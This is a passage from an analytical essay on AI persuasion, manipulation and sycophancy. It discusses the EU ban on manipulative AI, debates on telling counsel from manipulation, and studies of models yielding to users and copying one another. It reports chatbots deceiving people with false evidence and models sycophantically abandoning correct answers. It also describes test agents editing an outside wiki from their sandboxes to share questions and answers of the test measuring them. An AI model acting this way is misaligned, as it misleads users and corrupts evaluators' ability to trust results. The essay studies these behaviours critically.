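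The chatbot's technique would very probably count as deceptive. The second requirement is harder to meet, because believing something about aircraft is not yet a decision to do anything. The third is not met either, since nothing suggests that the belief led to significant harm, and in the experiment a correction brought it down to 10. So the chatbot would not meet the test, even though it moved someone by 50 points with false evidence. If it had invented medical trials to persuade a diabetic to stop taking insulin, and she had believed them, it would meet all three requirements.

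Hackenburg's donation experiment does not meet the test, for different reasons. The AI did change a real decision, but its instructions were to do so with facts about what donations achieve. The average donor lost about 21 pence, which went to a children's charity.

The ban may be hard to apply to politics because it requires significant harm. A chatbot that used false claims to sway a million voters slightly could decide an election while leaving each voter almost unharmed. The Act counts harm to groups, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely. For AI intended to influence votes, the Act mostly relies on separate duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and keeping records.

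### Whether counsel differs from manipulation

A court can decide case by case, on the evidence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has the harder problem of designing an AI that does not want to manipulate people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that no principled line separates manipulation from good advice.

Byrnes starts from the fact that people's goals are unsettled and easy to change. Even true information can change what someone wants, so an AI cannot help people and leave their goals untouched. It needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. According to Byrnes, we normally decide this by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob and so say that Bob manipulated him. But this treats a free choice as one with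 no earlier cause, and Ahmed's choices always have causes, including his upbringing, his mood and what other people have told him.

The better an AI can predict how people will respond, the less it will need the idea that their choices begin with them. Byrnes expects that a rule against manipulation will then stop constraining the AI, as often happens with people. People who are good at changing others' desires tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and an AI with a strong goal of its own could describe its behaviour in equally flattering terms.

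Byrnes considers several ways around the problem. One is to build an AI that does not care what people end up believing. But he wants AI to explain difficult truths, and he doubts it could do this well without caring whether people understood. Another is to compare what people come to want with what they would want after unlimited reflection. He is unsure whether such reflection would lead to a definite answer, and does not know how to give an AI such an abstract goal.

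One commenter replied that the clear cases are enough to work with. If people agree in advance to let someone change them, as they do with a therapist or life coach, the influence is guidance. Another commenter objected that plenty of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. People who consent are only predicting that they will welcome the change, and they can be wrong.

The appeal to clear cases works well for law, because the European ban can cover the chatbot that lies to a diabetic even if nobody can say exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation. It works less well for an AI that is searching for the most effective way to reach a goal, since if its designers forbid only the clear cases, it will look for something effective among the unclear ones. A third commenter suggested telling the AI to report anything its users might consider manipulative, so that the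 users could decide. That would help if the AI reported honestly, but it might still learn to influence people in ways they would not think to object to.

Another commenter thought that our ordinary idea of manipulation is quite precise once we ask what it evolved to do, which was to help people track whose interests an exchange served. On this view, persuading someone of something is counsel if it is good for them, even if you benefit too, and manipulation if it is good for you and bad for them. The commenter measured interests by evolutionary fitness, so the test resembles the biologists' question of whether a receiver benefits from responding to a signal.

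This explains why we care about manipulation better than it defines it. By this test, Irving was only giving Tonya counsel when he manipulated her into leaving her partner. The jailbroken model in Costello's first experiment used some false claims to argue people out of conspiracy theories, and that would also count as counsel if it left them better off.

Fitness is also a poor measure of what is good for a person. A doctor who helps a woman find reliable contraception may reduce the number of children she has, but if that is what she wants, he has not manipulated her. If we measure her interests by what she wants, we have to choose between what she wanted before the conversation and what she wants after it, which is Byrnes's problem again. The test is still a useful warning when a chatbot's advice regularly benefits the company that runs it and harms the user.

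### Human openness as a safety problem

Byrnes looks for the fault in the influencer, but the computer scientist Wei Dai argues that people's openness to influence is a safety problem in itself. Dai compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Someone who knows how such a system works can also design an input, called an adversarial example, that makes it fail. For instance, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice.

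Dai thinks human values probably have similar weaknesses. People may judge sensibly only in a small range of situations, and a capable persuader could lead them outside it. Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults are possible examples of people doing this to one another. If Dai is right, an AI that does what its users want may still be unsafe, because another AI, or the same one by accident, could change what they want.

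One respondent doubted the comparison because image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to those they were trained on, while people have used reasoning to cope with mathematics, cities and much else that our ancestors never met. Dai accepted that people have some protection, because they can use intuition to catch mistakes in their careful reasoning, and the reverse. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai doubted that they would protect people from a much stronger persuader.

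The experiments give this worry some support, since people moved about as far towards false theories as away from them. But the models persuaded people with ordinary claims, and tailoring those claims to the individual added little, so the experiments do not show that chatbots have found anything like an adversarial example for people. However, the most deliberate attempt to optimise persuasion in Hackenburg's first study involved choosing among only 12 to 20 draft replies at a time, a far more limited search than Dai has in mind.

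Becoming harder to influence would be a poor general defence. People who are certain of their values can tell an AI to block every message that might change those values, but people who think they may be mistaken would lose the chance to learn. Dai therefore fears that competition between persuasive AIs will favour those who are already closed-minded. Blocking would also have kept out the corrections in Costello's experiments. Participants who had come to believe a false theory gave it up because they were still willing to listen to a chatbot minutes after learning that one had deceived them.

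## Language models that give in to users and to one another

People also influence chatbots. If a user insists that a chatbot's correct answer is wrong, the chatbot may apologize and give an incorrect one. Researchers call this sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

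Simon's explanation of docility doesn't apply to language models. On his account, people who took advice left more offspring, so the disposition spread. A model has no offspring, and it doesn't go hungry if others reject it. It may give in because it learned to write from text by people who give in, or because its developers rewarded answers that people liked. Either way, it could have picked up the behaviour without the circumstances that made it worthwhile for people. Even if deferring to others was good for our ancestors, that is no reason to think it makes a model more accurate.

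McKay and Dennett's comparison with watches fits a model better than it fits a person, because a model, like a watch, was designed. If its developers wanted accuracy, a model that gives up accurate answers under pressure is malfunctioning, even if it does exactly what its training rewarded. But developers also want people to keep using their models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers tend to gain from the extra use that sycophantic models attract, while users bear most of the risks.

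### When models learn to agree

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns to give the kind of answer that people chose over an alternative. Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

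Yang and colleagues checked this on three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage. They measured how often the models dropped correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, and were too gentle with people who asked for advice. The table shows averages for the three models.

| | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
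|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Being too gentle | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training made little difference. After pre-training, the models already sided with the user on the opinion questions well over half the time, so imitating human writing may be enough to produce some of the tendency. One model's largest rise on these questions, 11.7 percentage points, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Neither the imitation explanation nor the preference-training explanation predicts this rise.

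These results don't show that human approval is harmless. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so those examples could have passed on a tendency to agree. The researchers also found that strengthening a particular pattern of internal activity made the models more sycophantic. In the preference data, the answers people chose activated this pattern more, on average, than those they rejected.

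### How often models give in

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Newer models still give in often. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in longer conversations, 390 of which encouraged sycophancy. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

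In the other 110 conversations, the user deserved some support. Seven of the eight models failed in at most 5.5% of these. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic, but they failed more often to give support where it was due. A developer who looked only at the sycophancy score would miss this increase in failures.

### Telling correction from capitulation

The usual measure of sycophancy is the flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticise it for not distinguishing between correcting a mistake and giving in. A tester can separate the two by using questions with known answers. The tester proposes the right answer if the model's first answer is wrong and a wrong answer if it is right, using the same wording and confidence in both cases.

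In an invented example, two models each start with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and adopt the tester's answer whenever they change their own.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after a correct challenge | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Changes after an incorrect challenge | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| All changes | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Right answers at the end | 160 | 100 |

Model A and Model B both have a flip rate of 40%, but Model A is seven times as likely to change its answer after a correct challenge as after an incorrect one, while Model B is equally likely to change after either. A model that never changed an answer would score better than Model A on flip rate, but would finish with 60 fewer right answers.

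Seeing one of these models change its answer doesn't help an observer tell which model it is, unless the observer knows which answer is right. A change to a wrong answer is four times as likely to come from Model B as from the other model, so it is good evidence that the model is Model B.

Whether yielding helps also depends on which answers users challenge. Suppose both models get 900 of 1,000 questions right at first, and users challenge 90 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Model A loses 9 right answers and gains 35, finishing with 926. Model B loses 36 and gains 20, finishing with 884. If users challenged every answer, even Model A would drop to 880, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones but is only seven times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

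Models also change some answers when the user doesn't object, so a tester needs to compare the same conversations with and without the objection. Huang and Zhang did this with eleven models, in about 760,000 replays. On hard arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection. A simple flip rate would have counted all of those changes as yielding.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved very differently on the arithmetic problems. When a user objected, Sonnet gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, and 65 points when the user mildly questioned the model's answer. Sonnet visibly redid its sums in 15% of replies when nobody objected, but in 70 to 91% after most of the polite objections. At least 84% of those recalculations ended with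 the right answer. Haiku usually switched without showing any new work. When the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

An objection that contains no argument can therefore still be useful if it prompts the model to check its work. But checking can fail when the conversation already contains a bad argument. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 worked solutions with an error in one step and presented them as its own. It corrected 57% of these after a mild objection and 38% after a firmer one, while it abandoned 6% and 4% of sound solutions. It still distinguished faulty solutions from sound ones well, but it corrected wrong answers less often when they came with a faulty solution than when they stood alone.

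A tester also needs to vary the wording. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, how much stated opinions swayed a model was almost unrelated to how much challenges did. All else being equal, the effects were about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were nearly evenly split. People also rely on others more when they are unsure, as Morgan's participants did, so yielding on those questions is weaker evidence of a fault.

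### Votes that other agents can see

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work on a task together, so models also face pressure from one another. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a question with no right answer. The researchers asked each model to imagine itself in a meeting of 20 that would choose a fruit to display in a room. They told it that it privately preferred an apple, for example, and that everyone it had asked preferred a banana, and then had it vote. They ran each version 120 times and also swapped the fruits.

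When four people disagreed with them, four of the six models went along with the group more often if told that everyone would see their names and votes than if the vote was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely responded to this, but went along much more often when told that the vote would affect its performance evaluation. Five models conformed more when told that the others had seen the room and knew its lighting. The sixth, a small Llama model, hardly conformed under any condition.

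When people vote differently in public than they do anonymously, it is a sign of normative influence, because they value others' approval. These models had nothing to gain from the approval of an imaginary committee. They may have learned from human writing that people in such meetings tend to go along, and produced votes that fitted the scene. Bito and colleagues also compared one model's internal activity across conditions, and their results suggest that public voting and better-informed colleagues affect it through different mechanisms. If so, the distinction between normative and informational influence would be useful for models, even if nothing in them corresponds to a fear of rejection.

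Giving way over a fruit isn't a fault, and many people would call it good manners. Giving way is a fault when a developer has several agents vote to get independent opinions. The developer can guard against it the same way a committee can, by hiding the votes until all of them are in.

### Groups that stay on the wrong side

An agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently in a group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent began with one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, told it every other agent's opinion, and asked which opinion it supported. Agents didn't remember earlier steps.

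One question was whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex. Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 consistently moved towards self-identification when they began evenly split. When 35 of the agents began in favour of biological sex, some groups settled on each view. When 45 did, nearly all the groups stayed with biological sex. On another question, agents running on the same model always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few supported it at first.

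Let m be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The researchers found that, for nearly all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chooses A closely followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The tanh function is S-shaped. β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the model's own preference for A. The table uses invented values of h, with β set to 2.

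| | Weak preference for A (h = 0.1) | Strong preference for A (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A when the group is evenly split | 60% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing A when 10% of the group supports it | 6% | 23% |

If 10% of the group supports A and the preference is weak, each new choice has only a 6% chance of being A, so support for A falls to about 4%. With the strong preference, the chance is 23%, so support for A grows and A eventually wins. At this value of β, if h is below about 0.27, a large group can get stuck on the side it would not otherwise choose.

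By this measure, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the questions with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of their members on the side they would not otherwise choose. It correctly identified which questions the groups got stuck on and which they recovered on.

"Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the position it reaches from an even split, whether or not that position is right or does any harm. The agents also heard no arguments, which might have helped them recover. But the agents gave weight to the majority even though its opinions contained no information about the question, because the researchers had assigned them. In an information cascade, at least the first few people have evidence of their own. A developer who tested a single agent would not have seen this result.

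### Agents that copied one another on a wiki

These groups were simulations, but agents have also influenced one another outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit a small German wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they worked in. The test was a series of timed questions about public statistics. Agents that were further along wrote the questions and their answers on the wiki for others doing the same task, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group could pass information to the next only through the wiki.

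*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 wiki edits made under 1,201 usernames and found that agents copied whatever they could see, roughly in proportion to how common it was. If a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, an agent had about a one in five chance of choosing it next. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Agents also copied the wording on the page they were writing on, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of questions. When the most common wording on the page differed from that on the wider wiki, they used the page's wording 72% of the time.

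The researchers then simulated agents that only copied, apart from a small rate of invention or error. In the simulation, 19% of pages attracted at least five usernames, compared with 21% of the real pages. The simulated usernames contained 252 different parts, and the real ones contained 256. The real agents could therefore have produced similar results without judging which pages were useful or which names were good.

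In Boyd and Richerson's terms, this is random copying with D at 0 rather than conformist transmission, because common choices gained no extra advantage. The simulated groups of 50 had S-shaped responses. This may be because the wiki agents were choosing names and abbreviations, and the choice hardly mattered as long as others understood it, while the simulated groups saw a full count of opinions on disputed questions. Acerbi's warning also applies here, because several rules of copying can fit the same pattern across a population. The wiki's records also show only what an agent could have read, not what it did read.

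Copying names and abbreviations was sensible because it gave newcomers a shared vocabulary and led them to the pages where help was most likely. Copying answers is riskier, and the study didn't measure how many of the answers were right. Like Rogers's snerdwumps, agents that copied an answer relied on another agent to have looked it up. Anyone able to add agents or messages to such a group could exploit its readiness to copy.

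### When parts of one system influence one another

Several agents can also be parts of a single system, with one of them dividing up a job and handing out the pieces. In a comment under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes's post about manipulation, a reader argues that such a system could not work if its parts manipulated one another. The others in the discussion call him John, and he is very probably John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher whose ideas the post discusses. His argument goes like this:

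1. A general intelligence solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones and passing each to a part that can reason in its own right.
2. A part could often reach its own goal more easily by changing another part's goal, so that both worked on the same thing.
3. If parts did this all the time, the system would be unable to solve complicated problems.
4. So any general intelligence that works must have something that stops its parts from manipulating one another.

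If this is right, there may be a natural way to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, though Byrnes doubts it. Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't define that distinction and depends on the assumption in the first step.

Byrnes rejects that assumption for people. Suppose someone wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. A very hot dryer would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes thinks the wish to look nice stays active in the background while the person thinks about drying, so they reject the dryer. On this view, no separate part of the mind is tempted to delete the wish.

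Wentworth replied that the part working on the sweater would have no reason to delete the other goal, but would gain by drawing attention away from it. People do get so caught up in a small task that they forget its purpose. Byrnes answered that people usually notice afterwards that they missed their real goal, and learn from it.

Another commenter pointed out that the brain mostly works on one problem at a time, so its parts have less need for a truce. But a person's present self still has to deal with a later one. Someone else observed that a person who needs to buy food might tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but wouldn't think of vomiting to be hungrier at the shop. Something keeps that plan from coming to mind, even without separate parts.

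Other replies suggested what that something might be in an AI. One suggestion was to give each part a restricted problem, so that a part planning a route to the shop could consider turning left but not changing what the system wants. Another was that parts would learn to block the tricks that worked on them. The influence that remained would look like ordinary argument, with evidence and open disagreement, because a good reasoner wouldn't want to become immune to those. That would support Wentworth's hope for a natural line, but only if parts learn to resist tricks faster than they learn to invent them. Otherwise, another commenter suggested, one part's goal could spread through the whole system like an epidemic.

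The third step of the argument is sound, since a system whose parts constantly hijacked one another would get nothing done. But Wentworth himself says that people lose sight of their goals even when their thinking basically works, so a single case of one part diverting another is weak evidence that a system is failing.

### How human groups cope

Human groups work even though their members change one another's goals all the time. For example, on a busy night a head waiter might persuade the pastry chef to drop an elaborate dessert and help with the main courses. This changes the chef's goal and helps the restaurant. If the waiter did it only to get home early, it would hurt the restaurant, but probably not enough to close it. Companies and armies survive a lot of this self-interested persuasion, partly because people can refuse, complain or leave.

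So if one part of a system influences another's goals, that doesn't mean the system is failing, and a rule against all such influence would also stop useful changes of plan. As with Simon's docility, openness to these changes benefits the group as long as harmful ones are rare enough. A developer could test an AI system's parts the way a tester would compare Models A and B, by measuring how often a part changes its goal when the change would help the whole system and how often it does so when the change would not help.

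Restraint between parts may also depend on a shared goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell describe a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed, and so leaves the other chefs the resources they need and even cleans a counter for them. The same chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They suggest that the restraint could extend further, since people with very different goals often need the same things. But the agents on the German wiki, which had much the same task, cooperated well by sharing the answers to a test that OpenAI was using to measure them.
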